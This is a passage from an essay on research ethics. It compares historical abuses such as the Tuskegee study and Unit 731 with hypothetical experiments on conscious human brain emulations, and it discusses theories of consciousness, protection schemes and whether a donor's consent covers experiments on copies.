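From 1932 to 1972, the Public Health Service studied Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, 399 with syphilis and 201 without. They were citizens, mostly poor farm workers, and were not prisoners or patients in an institution. Doctors told them they were being treated for "bad blood" and passed off diagnostic spinal taps as therapy. The original plan was to observe untreated syphilis for six to eight months, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study*. When penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, the doctors withheld it.

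The Public Health Service researchers who ran the Tuskegee syphilis study justified it as an observation of nature, on the assumption that the men would have gone without treatment anyway. That was plausible in 1932, because the men were poor and their county had few doctors. Officials later helped make it true by giving local physicians lists of the men and asking the physicians not to treat them.

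Doctors could read about the Tuskegee syphilis study in medical journals from 1936 onwards. A committee at the Center for Disease Control reviewed it in 1969 and decided to continue it, according to the historian Allan Brandt's *Racism and Research*. It ended only after Peter Buxtun, a Public Health Service employee who had been complaining since 1966, took the story to the press. By then at least 28 of the men, and perhaps more than 100, had died directly of syphilis, and 74 subjects were still alive. An official panel found the study "ethically unjustified". The survivors did not get authorised treatment until March 1973.

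### How the exclusions worked

Five mechanisms recur in these cases, though only convenient access was important in all of them.

| Case | Loss of legal status | Dehumanising language | "They would suffer or die anyway" | Convenient access | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims | Complete: the women were property | Part of slavery generally | Nobody else could cure them | Owners lent the women | None |
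| Nazi camps | Imprisonment without trial; Jews lost full citizenship | "Useless eaters", "asocial" | Some were under sentence of death | Camps full of prisoners | Lies to relatives, killing of witnesses |
| Unit 731 | Delivery without trial | "Logs" | The unit meant to kill them all | Military police supplied them | False names, burned buildings |
| Guatemala | None | Not central | Berta seemed to be dying | Barracks, prisons, an asylum | Unpublished for decades |
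| Willowbrook | None, but parents decided | Not central | The main defence | New admissions | None |
| Tuskegee | None | Racial assumptions about the men | The main defence | Poverty and a shortage of doctors | From the men, not from doctors |

Dehumanizing language seems to have mattered less than people often assume. Calling prisoners "logs" probably made the work easier for Unit 731's staff, but Cutler and Krugman ran their experiments without any such term. The claim that the subjects would suffer anyway mattered more, because it let doctors think they were adding little or no harm. At Nuremberg, the surgeon Karl Gebhardt defended the Ravensbrück operations by arguing that his Polish subjects had already been sentenced to death. *Die Genese des Informed Consent im Kontext der medizinischen Forschungsethik 1900–1931* (Moll and Krischel, 2023) explains that German doctors had long called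 dying patients *corpora vilia*, worthless bodies.

This defence is weak because the researchers or their employers often controlled the outcome they called inevitable. The German state had passed the death sentences, New York had crowded the wards, and the Public Health Service kept the Tuskegee men from getting penicillin. Sims is the exception, since he had not caused the injuries he was trying to repair.

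### Rules and recognised status were not enough

Germany had better rules on human experiments than most countries, yet abuses still happened there. This makes it hard to conclude that these people suffered because nobody had recognised them as persons, and that proper rules and legal status would have saved them.

Prussia issued the first directive in 1900, after a scandal over the venereologist Albert Neisser. He had injected eight healthy people, prostitutes among them, with serum from syphilis patients, and four later developed the disease. Neisser maintained that the women had caught it in the "normal" way. A disciplinary court fined him 300 marks, and the minister banned non-therapeutic procedures on anyone who had not clearly consented after a proper explanation. According to Moll and Krischel, Paul Ehrlich still had his new syphilis drug tested on several hundred patients without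 their consent.

Germany then issued national guidelines in February 1931, partly because of a disaster at Lübeck, where 251 newborns swallowed a contaminated tuberculosis vaccine and 72 died of the disease, according to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. The text, translated as *German Guidelines on Human Experimentation* (1931), prohibits scientific experiments without consent, experiments on the dying, and any that endanger people under 18. It also requires animal studies first, and it condemns the exploitation of social hardship, which the Nuremberg Code does not mention. The guidelines remained formally valid under the Nazis until 1945, or 1948 by Ghooi's account, so the doctors at Dachau were breaking their own country's rules.

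The guidelines contained no exception for Jews, foreigners or prisoners. They also set no penalties and required no approval from anyone outside the hospital, leaving responsibility with the physician in charge. Their protection therefore depended on the physician accepting that they applied to the subject. Czech and colleagues argue that Nazi doctors did have a medical ethics, contrary to common belief, but that it put the health of the German people above everything else and excluded large numbers of human beings from that people. They also reject the idea that only a few doctors were to blame, since doctors joined the Nazi Party in higher proportions than any other profession. Few refused to take part in the regime's medical crimes, although those who did were rarely punished.

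The men in the Tuskegee study remained legal persons throughout its forty years, so legal personhood was not enough to protect them. Belonging to the group in charge did not always protect people either. People's Daily's *Japanese scholar discloses new evidence of brutal human experiments by Japanese military* (2026) reports the historian Seiya Matsuno's finding that Japanese army surgeons deliberately gave malaria to their own soldiers who were in hospital with mental illnesses.

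Legal status still mattered after the abuse. The Tuskegee survivors and the families of the dead sued, and in 1974 the government settled for about 10 million dollars. Anarcha, who was enslaved, could not have sued. An emulation that federal regulations counted as a human subject would therefore gain something, but that status would not protect it from a laboratory that nobody was checking.

### "Software", "data" and "already dead"

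A laboratory that wanted to avoid such checks could describe an emulation as software, as data or as already dead. Each description is partly true, which is an important difference from Unit 731, where staff called their prisoners "logs" but knew they were people.

An emulation is software, but that does not settle whether it feels anything. People may conclude from the word that it feels nothing. Reviewers might then, out of habit, accept unlimited virtual surgery on a model far more detailed than Jung and colleagues' crude one.

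The word "data" suits a saved state, which is inactive. It suits a running copy much less well, because it directs attention to the donor's privacy and away from the copy. Hallervorden viewed the brains he studied in a similar way. He treated them as anatomical material to be labelled and stored, and left the question of how the patients had died to others.

The donor in the thousand-copy experiment is already dead. Describing the copies as "already dead" too would work as *corpora vilia* did, by suggesting that they had nothing left to lose. If they are conscious, each has more than eight subjective years to lose, or to spend in distress. The laboratory might say instead that it was going to delete the copies anyway. This repeats Krugman's argument and its weakness, because the deletion would be the laboratory's own decision.

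Researchers could also argue in their defence that the copies would not exist without the experiment. This defence has no parallel in the historical cases, because those victims existed before the researchers found them. Somebody could reasonably hold that eight tolerable years are better than none, but it would not follow that whoever creates a being may do anything to it, and few people would accept that reasoning from a parent.

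Researchers could obtain subjects and keep their work secret more easily than in any of the six cases. Cutler needed an asylum and Sims needed slaveholders, but a laboratory could make its subjects by copying a file. It would have no bodies to bury and no buildings that might make neighbours suspicious. Anyone who objected would also have very little time to act. Buxtun spent about six years trying to stop the Tuskegee study, and a copy running at 100 times normal speed would live through about 600 years in that time.

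### Whether the analogy assumes its conclusion

People who think emulations are mere machines will object that this comparison begs the question. Sims's patients and the prisoners at Dachau were human beings in obvious pain, and the researchers wronged them by ignoring it, whereas nobody knows whether an emulation would feel pain. The choice of cases is also biased, because people mostly remember the exclusions that turned out to be wrong. Scientists deny moral standing to weather models and cells in a dish every day, and nobody calls for an inquiry. If emulations feel nothing, comparing them with murdered prisoners insults the prisoners and could delay treatments for people who certainly can suffer.

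This objection defeats any argument that infers the personhood of software directly from Tuskegee. A more modest analogy concerns who decides and what they stand to gain. Ishii wanted weapons, Sims wanted a cure, and the Tuskegee doctors wanted to follow their subjects to autopsy. All of them could get what they wanted more easily if their subjects did not count, and the subjects had little or no say in whether they did. A laboratory that had paid for a brain scan and built 1,000 copies would have a similar interest in finding that the copies were only software. It might be right, but its word would be poor evidence, much as a drug company's word is poor evidence that its own drug is safe.

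A company that sold emulations of dead relatives would profit if customers believed they were buying a person, so its claims that the emulations were conscious would deserve as little trust as denials from people with an interest in denying it.

Having someone other than the experimenter decide is not enough either. *US Doctors Infected Hundreds of Guatemalans with Syphilis* (Ross, 2011) reports that the US surgeon general was among the officials who approved the Guatemala research. The committee that let the Tuskegee study continue in 1969 did not run it day to day, and Willowbrook had several layers of approval. These reviewers may have had nothing personal to gain, but they shared the researchers' aims and much of their outlook. It took a disaffected employee and the press to end the Tuskegee study, and a historian to uncover the Guatemala research.

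An impartial observer could watch an emulation's output for a week, see what looked like distress, and still not know whether anybody was suffering. The outsiders in these cases did not face that difficulty. Anyone who had seen a man shivering in a tank at Dachau, or read Cutler's notes on Berta, could tell that something terrible was happening.

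## How to protect a subject whose consciousness is uncertain

Apparent distress in an emulation would be hard to interpret because scientists and philosophers disagree about what consciousness depends on. Functionalists think it depends on what the brain does, not on what it is made of. Computational functionalists think a system is conscious if and only if it carries out the right kind of computation. If they are right, a faithful enough emulation would be conscious, because it would carry out the computations that made the donor conscious.

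A well-known argument for functionalism is based on a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that pass on exactly the same signals. The patient would keep talking and behaving as before. It seems odd to suppose that experience faded without the patient noticing, or that it vanished with one particular neuron. Opponents can reply that the patient would report no change even if experience had faded or vanished, because the signals that produce speech stayed the same.

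Many people who have thought about the question lean towards the functionalist answer. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked 67 experts how likely it is that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. The median answer was 90 percent and the most common was 100 percent. "Possible in principle" is a weak claim, though, and people who agree to answer such a survey may take the idea more seriously than their colleagues do.

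### Reasons for doubt

A computer model of a storm makes nothing wet, and a computer model of a brain might likewise describe consciousness without producing it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues in reply that the relevant computation is a causal structure in the machine itself, not an observer's interpretation. This reply depends on consciousness being like arithmetic, which a computer really does, rather than like wetness, which it can only model.

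Biological naturalists compare consciousness to wetness, which simulated water lacks. The neuroscientist Anil Seth ties consciousness to the body's constant work of keeping itself alive, a view that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises as having something at stake. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), events at every scale in a brain, from ion channels to brain-wide rhythms, affect one another so closely that a change at one scale alters the whole computation, whereas a digital computer keeps its levels separate. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) reports that biological naturalism has recently been gaining support.

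In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) criticizes emulation itself, arguing that a wiring diagram leaves out chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, which change how neurons respond and can switch whole circuits on or off. In *C. elegans*, these chemicals act on every neuron and synapse. A drug can calm someone, probably without changing any connections, so the diagram cannot contain everything that matters to a state of mind. The economist Robin Hanson replies in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that nearly everyone who discusses emulation already expected wiring to be insufficient. If so, Mandelbaum's point makes emulation harder but not impossible.

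Mandelbaum also presents an argument by the philosopher Ned Block that would count against even a very detailed emulation being conscious. In a classic experiment, people briefly see 12 letters in three rows of four. If a cue then points to one row, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can report only three or four letters in all. Block infers that they consciously saw all 12 but could make only a few available for report. If he is right, consciousness is more than availability to reasoning and speech, contrary to global workspace theory, a leading functionalist account. Block thinks consciousness depends on the brain's particular biology. Others interpret the experiment differently, and Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is still a serious contender.

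### Why an emulation is a better candidate than a chatbot

A faithful emulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues define it, would report fear for the same internal reasons as the donor, whereas a chatbot that says it is afraid may only be reproducing a kind of sentence common in the human writing it learned from. A close enough copy of a human brain would also have whatever functional organisation turned out to matter for consciousness, so an ethics board would not have to choose between functionalist theories, as it might have to with a chatbot that could satisfy one and fail another.

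It remains uncertain whether the model is detailed enough and whether living tissue matters in itself. Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that asking a human emulation whether it was conscious and in pain would start to provide relevant information. Hanson is less hopeful, because an emulation would by design feel compelled to believe it was conscious, and everyone else would remain unsure. Both could be right, since a baffled response would suggest a bad model, while a yes would show only that the model was good.

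The hardware could also affect whether an emulation is conscious. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* argues that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, while a duplicate shares the brain's relevant physical properties and causal processes. Chips with physical artificial neurons might come closer to duplication than ordinary processors. A board that took the biological view seriously would therefore have to ask what hardware the emulations ran on, and review the experiment again if the laboratory changed that hardware.

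### The principle of analogy

Sandberg proposed the principle of analogy, under which researchers assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and "treat it correspondingly" until they have good reason not to (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). Sandberg devised the rule for emulated animals. If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, researchers should not pinch an emulated mouse's tail either, and they could give the emulation virtual painkillers or leave the pain system out of the model. In the Live Science interview, Sandberg took the same position on human emulations, saying that even people who doubt that these emulations feel anything or deserve rights had better assume that they do.

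This rule only puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to treat an emulation worse than the original, so following it doesn't require believing that the emulation is conscious. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) defend a similar burden in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. Their "no-relevant-difference argument" concludes that an AI that differed from human beings in no morally relevant respect would deserve the same consideration. A biological naturalist can answer that living tissue is a relevant difference, but would then have to show that it is.

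Giving an emulation the same protections as the animal or person it was copied from has several problems. It carries over the faults of existing protections, so an emulated mouse would get as little from the US Animal Welfare Act as a laboratory mouse does. It gives no guidance on pausing, copying or restoring a subject, because nobody can do these things to an animal or a patient. It could also be expensive, because flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations. Sandberg argued that if doctors may not end the life of a person in that condition, researchers may not switch off the emulation, and they could end up maintaining many such patients with no realistic hope of a cure.

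### Testing for consciousness first

A laboratory that tries to avoid these burdens by first testing whether its emulation is conscious faces a circular problem, which Wolfson (2026) describes for AI systems in general in *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research*. In Wolfson's view, the most reliable signs of consciousness appear when researchers isolate a system, frustrate its goals or cut off its input, and those tests would hurt a conscious subject. Researchers need a subject's consent before they run harmful tests, but only a conscious subject who understands the risks can consent, and researchers have to run the tests to find out whether there is one. Wolfson argues that respecting every refusal does not solve the problem, because a refusal may be only programmed output, as when a thermostat keeps the heating off in a warm room.

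The circle is easier to escape with a human emulation. Wolfson values sensory deprivation as a test because distress is hard to explain as programming when a system has no input and nobody trained it to show distress. Volunteers at McGill University broke down within 48 hours when researchers isolated them like this. A faithful emulation would presumably break down too, whether or not it felt anything, because it would model the mechanisms that cause the breakdown in people. The test would therefore reveal little except the accuracy of the model, which the laboratory could check more gently. A board could reject the test as a serious risk for almost no information, without first settling who could consent to it.

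Wolfson proposes grading protection by observable behaviour. The idea comes from the Talmud, the ancient compilation of Jewish law, whose rabbis ruled on cases involving infants, sleepers and others whose capacities were limited or unclear. Tier 1 is for systems that show no sign of inner experience, such as self-driving cars, which get only the care due to equipment. Tier 2 is for systems that show distress or lasting preferences, or that talk about themselves. Tier 3 is for humans and other beings whose consciousness is established or strongly presumed.

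In the upper two tiers, the board also gives the subject a score out of five for each of five capacities: agency (acting on one's own initiative), capability (power to affect the surroundings), knowledge, ethics (moral reasoning) and reasoning (foreseeing consequences). The board uses these scores to set a level of autonomy and a level of protection. More autonomy normally means less protection, because people who can look after their own interests need less of it.

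Suppose one of the thousand copies says on its third subjective day that it is frightened and wants the experiment to stop. The first two columns below give Wolfson's scores for a competent adult and for a hypothetical AI that shows distress when deprived of input. The third column applies the same scales to the copy.

| | Competent adult | AI showing distress | Copy reporting distress |
|---|---|---|---|
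| Tier | 3 | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Agency | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Capability | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Knowledge | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Ethics | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Reasoning | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Autonomy | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Protection | 1 | 4 | 1 or 5 |

The copy has the donor's abilities, so it scores like an adult on everything except capability. It can do little beyond talk and move around a simulated room. An autonomy score of 5 would normally bring a protection score of 1, the minimum. But Wolfson also argues that those who cannot protect themselves, such as babies and invalids, need more protection. That would justify a protection score of 5, which rules out harmful procedures altogether. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, compares an emulation's dependence to that of a very small child because anyone with access to the computer could change or erase it, even though it may have an adult's mind. The board should therefore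 base protection on what other people can do to the subject, and give the copy a 5 on both scales.

Wolfson lets a being with established consciousness keep its tier even if its behaviour later changes, as a person with locked-in syndrome does. The copy's tier is unclear because whether it inherits the donor's standing depends on a question about personal identity that the tiers don't address. This question would become urgent if the memory change left a copy unable to show distress. Wolfson thinks hidden consciousness is rare, since even Buddhist monks need years of training to separate what they feel from what they show, but a programmer could cause this separation in a copy by disconnecting its speech. A human emulation therefore should not drop to tier 1 merely because it has stopped complaining.

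### What AI and brain-tissue researchers have proposed

Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, write for laboratories, and ask them to commit publicly to five principles:

1. Give priority to research that helps prevent the mistreatment of conscious AI and clarifies its risks and benefits.
2. Develop conscious systems only if this contributes significantly to those aims and there are effective ways to minimise suffering.
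3. Proceed gradually, with strict safety protocols and advice from outside experts.
4. Share knowledge, but keep back details that would let irresponsible people build conscious systems and mistreat them.
5. Avoid overconfident or misleading claims about AI consciousness.

The thousand-copy experiment would fail the second principle, because its purpose is to improve working memory. Butlin and Lappas accept mixed motives only if researchers take extra care and the work also adds substantially to the understanding of consciousness. They suggest borrowing the "three Rs" of animal research: replacement, reduction and refinement. The laboratory would have to ask whether simpler models could replace human emulations, whether it could use fewer copies, and whether it could make the procedure less harmful. Under the fourth principle, it could not publish the saved state. But all of this is voluntary,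 so the laboratory could ignore it.

Biologists already experiment on human brain tissue whose status could become uncertain. They grow brain organoids, small structures resembling parts of the brain, from stem cells. In 2018 the largest were about four millimetres across and contained two to three million cells, compared with 86 billion neurons in an adult brain. Laboratories can also keep slices of tissue from brain surgery working for weeks. In *The ethics of experimenting with human brain tissue*, Farahany, Greely and colleagues (2018) thought it extremely unlikely that organoids or slices were conscious, but wanted guidelines before the models became more sophisticated. They noted that existing rules covered how researchers obtain, store and share tissue, but not what the tissue might come to feel. The Common Rule takes much the same approach to the donor and copies in emulation research.

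The group asked whether a brain model might one day need something like a guardian, independent of the researchers, as children have in some American custody disputes. For animals with transplanted human brain cells, they suggested that researchers could use anaesthetics to maintain a coma-like state, or keep brain activity below a fixed level. Scientists at Yale took similar precautions in 2019, when they restored some cellular functions in pig brains four hours after slaughter. They used drugs to suppress neuron firing, and had anaesthetics ready in case organised activity returned across the brain, which it did not. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research found no evidence that brain organoids were conscious or felt pain, so it did not require specialised review for them. Its guidelines did ask researchers to watch for ethical problems as organoids became more complex.

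Watching for problems is reasonable with organoids, which start as a few cells and slowly come to resemble a brain, but a human emulation would have an adult's complexity from its first successful run. The laboratory in the thousand-copy experiment also could not use the equivalent of anaesthesia, because it needs its subjects awake to test their working memory.

### Three policies and the cost of error

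An ethics board could give every human emulation full protection by default, as the principle of analogy implies, or it could scale protection to the evidence of consciousness, as Wolfson does. It could also forbid anyone to create emulations while their status is unclear. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel recommends against creating any AI system whose consciousness is uncertain, and fellow philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global moratorium on artificial consciousness until 2050.

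If the board wrongly treated the copies as mere software, it could allow thousands of years of suffering within a month. Wrongly treating them as conscious would also do harm. Most treatments for brain disorders that work in animals fail in people, as Farahany and Greely point out, so giving up a good model of the human brain could leave patients ill for longer. Butlin and Lappas add that misplaced concern for AI could divert money and attention from human welfare and provoke a backlash that makes sensible discussion harder.

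Some invented numbers show how a board might compare these costs. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance that the 1,000 copies are conscious and, if they are, a 10 percent chance for each copy that the memory change makes its whole run miserable. If every copy counts separately, the expected harm over their combined 8,200 subjective years is

0.15 × 0.10 × 8,200 = 123 years of misery.

Suppose also that the experiment would, on average, spare patients 100 years of comparable misery by bringing a treatment forward. If the board forbade it, patients would suffer those 100 years whether or not the copies felt anything. At a 15 percent chance of consciousness, the expected harm to the copies is more than 100 years, so the board should refuse. But if the board put the chance at 12 percent, the expected harm would fall to about 98 years and it should approve. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely.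 Cutting the experiment to 100 copies would make far more difference, since it would reduce the expected harm at 15 percent to about 12 years.

The average is also misleading because the copies are all built alike, so probably either all of them can suffer or none can. The board would be accepting a 15 percent chance of about 820 years of misery and an 85 percent chance of none. Wolfson cites Schwitzgebel's comparison to show why a low probability may not excuse this. Most people would refuse to roll a die and torture a conscious being if one particular number came up, even though the chance is only about 17 percent.

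Graded protection suits human emulations badly because the behaviour a review board can observe cannot show whether consciousness requires living tissue. The grade would therefore depend on the philosophical opinions of the board or of the laboratory advising it.

The case for refusing to create emulations is stronger than the case for refusing to create AI in general. Butlin and Lappas reject Metzinger's moratorium partly because companies may build conscious AI by accident, and a ban on studying consciousness would leave those companies unprepared. This concern does not apply to human emulations, because nobody will scan and rebuild a human brain by accident. Butlin and Lappas also argue that research can teach people how to prevent AI suffering. That applies to emulations as well, but scientists could learn much of it from emulated animals first. Chomanski objects that a ban could push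 the work onto a black market run by unscrupulous people.

A board could combine the two stricter policies. It could refuse permission to create human emulations until research on emulated animals was well advanced, and require full protection for any existing human emulations, since a ban on creating more would not protect them. Full protection would allow some research on emulations, as it does on people, but only with the emulation's own valid consent, and the laboratory has only the donor's consent.

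## Whether a donor's consent before scanning covers experiments on the emulation

The donor in the thousand-copy experiment signed a single form, but the laboratory needs permission for four things: preserving and scanning the brain, storing the data, starting an emulation from the data, and experimenting on the emulation. Documents that people sign today cover the first two fairly well. No standard document covers starting an emulation. The closest match for the experiment is a document used in dementia research for people who can no longer decide for themselves.

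### Documents that people already sign

Americans who leave their bodies to science make an anatomical gift. The South Dakota Legislature's *Revised Uniform Anatomical Gift Act*, a version of a widely adopted model law, defines this as a donation of all or part of a human body, taking effect after the donor's death, for transplantation, therapy, research or education. Donors can revoke the gift while they live. A donor symbol on a driving licence permits only transplantation or therapy, so a scanning laboratory would need a document that mentions research. If someone dies without having made or refused a gift, relatives can make one, and if the adult children disagree, the majority decides. A laboratory could therefore lawfully acquire the brain of a person who had never heard of emulation.

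An anatomical gift takes effect only once the donor is dead, so this law does not fit a scan that kills. It does fit cryonics, which freezes people after legal death in the hope of reviving them later. Alcor's *Last Will and Testament for Human Remains and Authorization of Anatomical Donation* gives Alcor, an Arizona cryonics non-profit, "full and complete custody and control" of a member's remains, and the member acknowledges that the preservation is a research project. Such a gift can override the family's wishes. After Orville Richardson's brother and sister buried him in Iowa, Alcor went to court for the body and won. According to the website Biostasis, it won partly because the state's anatomical-gift law took precedence over rules that would have let the siblings decide.

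Donors have much less control over what happens next. In Alcor's *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement Addendum*, members choose whether to have the head or the whole body frozen and whether Alcor may publish their names, but none of these choices concerns emulation or research on a revived mind. Under Alcor's *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership*, "human remains" include the "person", and Alcor may transfer them to another organisation with different policies if it can no longer look after them. The law professor Jean Steadman describes a largely unregulated trade in which "body brokers" often sell donated bodies without the family's knowledge. Somebody who signed the American Cryonics Society's *Consent for Cryopreservation* in the hope of regaining "my life, identity, and health" would probably not expect to be revived as the subject of a memory experiment.

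The rules on storing the scan are more detailed. Resneck explains in *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024) that the latest revision completely rewrote the paragraph on stored material. Researchers need free and informed consent to collect identifiable data, store it and reuse it in foreseeable ways. If they later want to use it in a way they did not foresee and cannot practicably ask again, an ethics committee must approve the use. The paragraph refers to the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Taipei on Ethical Considerations regarding Health Databases and Biobanks* (2002). Under that declaration, consent to indefinite future uses is valid only if donors know, among other things, the purpose of the collection, the risks, the rules of access and any commercial plans. A committee must also check whether the old consent is sufficient for each planned use. According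 to the association's *Advancing Equity and Ethical Governance in Health Data and Biobanks* (2026), it is revising the Taipei declaration, partly because of advances in AI, and held a third expert meeting in June 2026.

Since 2018, the Common Rule has had its own form of broad consent, which lets people agree to the storage of their identifiable information and tissue and to later research on them. The consent form must describe the research well enough for a reasonable person to expect the studies that follow, and must warn that the subject might have refused some of them. A reasonable donor who read "research on memory" would probably not expect a thousand copies to spend eight years each in a laboratory. A more basic problem is that this kind of consent covers only the study of information and tissue. It no more permits experiments on an emulation than consent to genome sequencing permits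 drug trials on the donor's identical twin.

Permission to start an emulation has a partial parallel in fertility law. In Britain, a clinic needs a man's written consent to use his stored sperm after his death. His consent permits the conception of a child but does not enrol that child in research.

The closest existing instrument for consenting to the experiment itself is an advance research directive. For example, a person with early Alzheimer's disease agrees in writing to join studies later, when they can no longer consent. An amendment to German law passed in 2016 requires such a document before an adult without capacity can join a drug trial that offers no personal benefit. In 1998 the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission proposed that a person could authorise a particular class of research, and a representative would later decide on enrolment and monitor the study. Riskier studies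 would need a more specific authorisation, and researchers would have to heed any objection from the subject, whatever the earlier document allowed.

The proposal never became a regulation, but by its standard the donor's broad consent would be far too vague for an experiment that may change the subjects' personalities.

### If the emulation is the donor

On the psychological theory of personal identity, a later person is the same as an earlier one if a chain of memories, intentions and character traits connects them and has the right kind of cause. Koene (2025) writes in *From Structure to Self* that brain emulation assumes this continuity can survive the procedure. Cerullo (2016) argues in *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation* that the brain's wiring carries identity, and points to patients whose brains fell electrically silent during hypothermia and who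 later woke as themselves. If neither an interruption nor a change of material ends a person, the emulation is the same person as the donor, and the consent given before scanning is its own, just as consent given before anaesthetic is still the patient's own after waking.

The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt applies this reasoning to consent in *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Rothblatt holds that a person and their "mindclone" are the same person, so the original's request is enough, much as somebody may authorise one facial operation or twenty-two. But Rothblatt adds the condition that no doctor may harm the patient without an offsetting benefit. The memory change would not cure any illness in the copies, and the laboratory is testing it mainly to benefit other people. A cosmetic patient can also cancel the remaining operations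 after the first.

Research subjects may withdraw at any time under the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule, and the Declaration of Taipei lets donors alter their consent to future uses of their data. If a copy is the donor, it has these rights too. When the copy asks to stop, the donor's earlier signature does not override that request. The donor could not have given up the right to withdraw in advance either, because the Common Rule forbids consent forms in which subjects waive their legal rights. To continue, the laboratory would have to argue that the copy was the donor when it signed the form but had become someone else when it objected.

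### If the copies are new people

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined surgeons dividing a man's brain and transplanting each half into the body of one of his identical brothers. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. Neither has a better claim to be him, and they cannot both be him because they are two different people.

The same logic applies to the thousand copies. If copies 1 and 2 were both the donor, they would be the same person, yet within an hour one might be bored and the other terrified. At most one copy can be the donor, and nothing distinguishes that one from the other 999.

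Parfit thought division was not as bad as death, because what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which the man has with both of the people who wake up. The donor could therefore have good reason to care about every copy. But caring about someone does not give a person authority over them, as with parents and their adult children. Parfit also thought it wrong to do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people, so even a donor who survived in the way that matters would have no special right to make the copies suffer.

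People who favour emulation disagree about branching. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) explains that some believe each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so terminating it would be a death. The paper cites Cerullo's own earlier work for this view, so a leading defender of the idea that people can survive emulation would still count the copies as separate people. Others think identity consists mainly of memories, and might allow branches to be deleted as long as the memories persist.

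If the copies are new people, the donor signed on behalf of others, which only the later codes allow. Resneck notes that the Declaration of Helsinki now requires a representative giving consent to consider the participant's expressed preferences and values. A dead donor cannot consider anything a copy says. Rothblatt instead proposes that a guardian or an ethics committee consent for a mind that does not exist yet, provided that the guardian cares more about that mind than about the experiment's success. A donor who signed to advance memory research might well fail that test.

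### Earlier wishes and present interests

Even if a copy is the donor, its wishes may conflict with the ones the donor wrote down. Philosophers and lawyers have debated similar conflicts in dementia care. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, an Alzheimer's patient whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo, while still well, had signed an order refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. He distinguished experiential interests, such as pleasure and freedom from pain, from critical interests, which concern what makes a whole life go well. He thought that doctors should obey the order and let Margo die, even though she was content, because only her earlier self could judge her critical interests.

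Rebecca Dresser, an expert on law and medical ethics, replied in the *Hastings Center Report* in 1995 that many people do not plan their lives as a coherent whole, and that healthy people who sign such orders know little about what dementia will be like for them. She argued that doctors should consider the patient in front of them, and Margo enjoyed her life.

Neither Dworkin's theory nor Dresser's would let a laboratory rely on the donor's consent if the copy objects while its mind is intact. Dworkin gave priority to a patient's earlier wishes because the patient could no longer make autonomous decisions. An unedited copy, if faithful, has all of the donor's adult abilities, and a competent person's change of mind replaces the earlier decision. Dresser would reach the same result from the copy's present interests.

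Dworkin and Dresser would disagree if the memory change damaged a copy's judgement. Suppose a copy can no longer follow a conversation but seems happy, and the donor left written instructions for the laboratory to delete any copy in this condition. Dworkin's argument supports deletion, and Dresser's supports letting the copy continue.

Suppose instead that the damaged copy begs to stop, but the donor, who had watched a parent die of dementia, wrote that the research should go on regardless. Helping to cure dementia could be one of the donor's critical interests, so Dworkin's argument gives the instruction some weight. But the instruction differs from Margo's order. Margo was refusing treatment, and that right has never included a right to have doctors hurt one's later self for the benefit of others. Both Dresser's view and the 1998 commission's rule on objections would require researchers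 to end the run.

Dworkin's approach also leaves unclear whose earlier wishes count. Each copy was competent between its start and the edit, and may have formed its own opinion of the experiment in that time. If so, the donor's consent form no longer records the copy's most recent competent wishes.

### What people who plan preservation expect

Several hundred people worldwide have chosen preservation after death, and thousands more have signed up, according to epocrates' *1 in 4 doctors say brain preservation after death could work* (2026). They are likely early donors, and they disagree about whether an emulation would be them. Frozen Futures' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* reports that about half of respondents thought a simulation built from a destructive scan would be them in the ways that matter. About 43 percent cared as much about the uploaded person they might be in 200 years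 as about themselves today. The survey sampled 244 people, largely from online cryonics communities, according to the Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We've Learned About Cryonicists*.

McKenzie and colleagues surveyed 22 people who work in preservation. Sixteen at least leaned towards regarding emulation as genuine revival, and five leaned against. The researchers told anyone uninterested in being preserved to answer as an acquaintance who had signed up might, so the answers don't purely reflect the respondents' own views. They also cite a survey of philosophers in which 40 percent thought a teletransporter would kill its passenger and 35 percent thought the passenger would survive.

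An earlier poll that seems to point the other way is weak evidence about attitudes to a detailed scan, because its questionnaire contrasted the brain with a digital version assembled from photos, emails and essays. In that poll, reported in *Worldwide Cryonics Attitudes About the Body, Cryopreservation, and Revival* (Swan, 2019), 57 percent of cryonicists believed only their actual brain could be "the real me". About a quarter wanted someone to wake them partway through revival and consult them about the form they would take.

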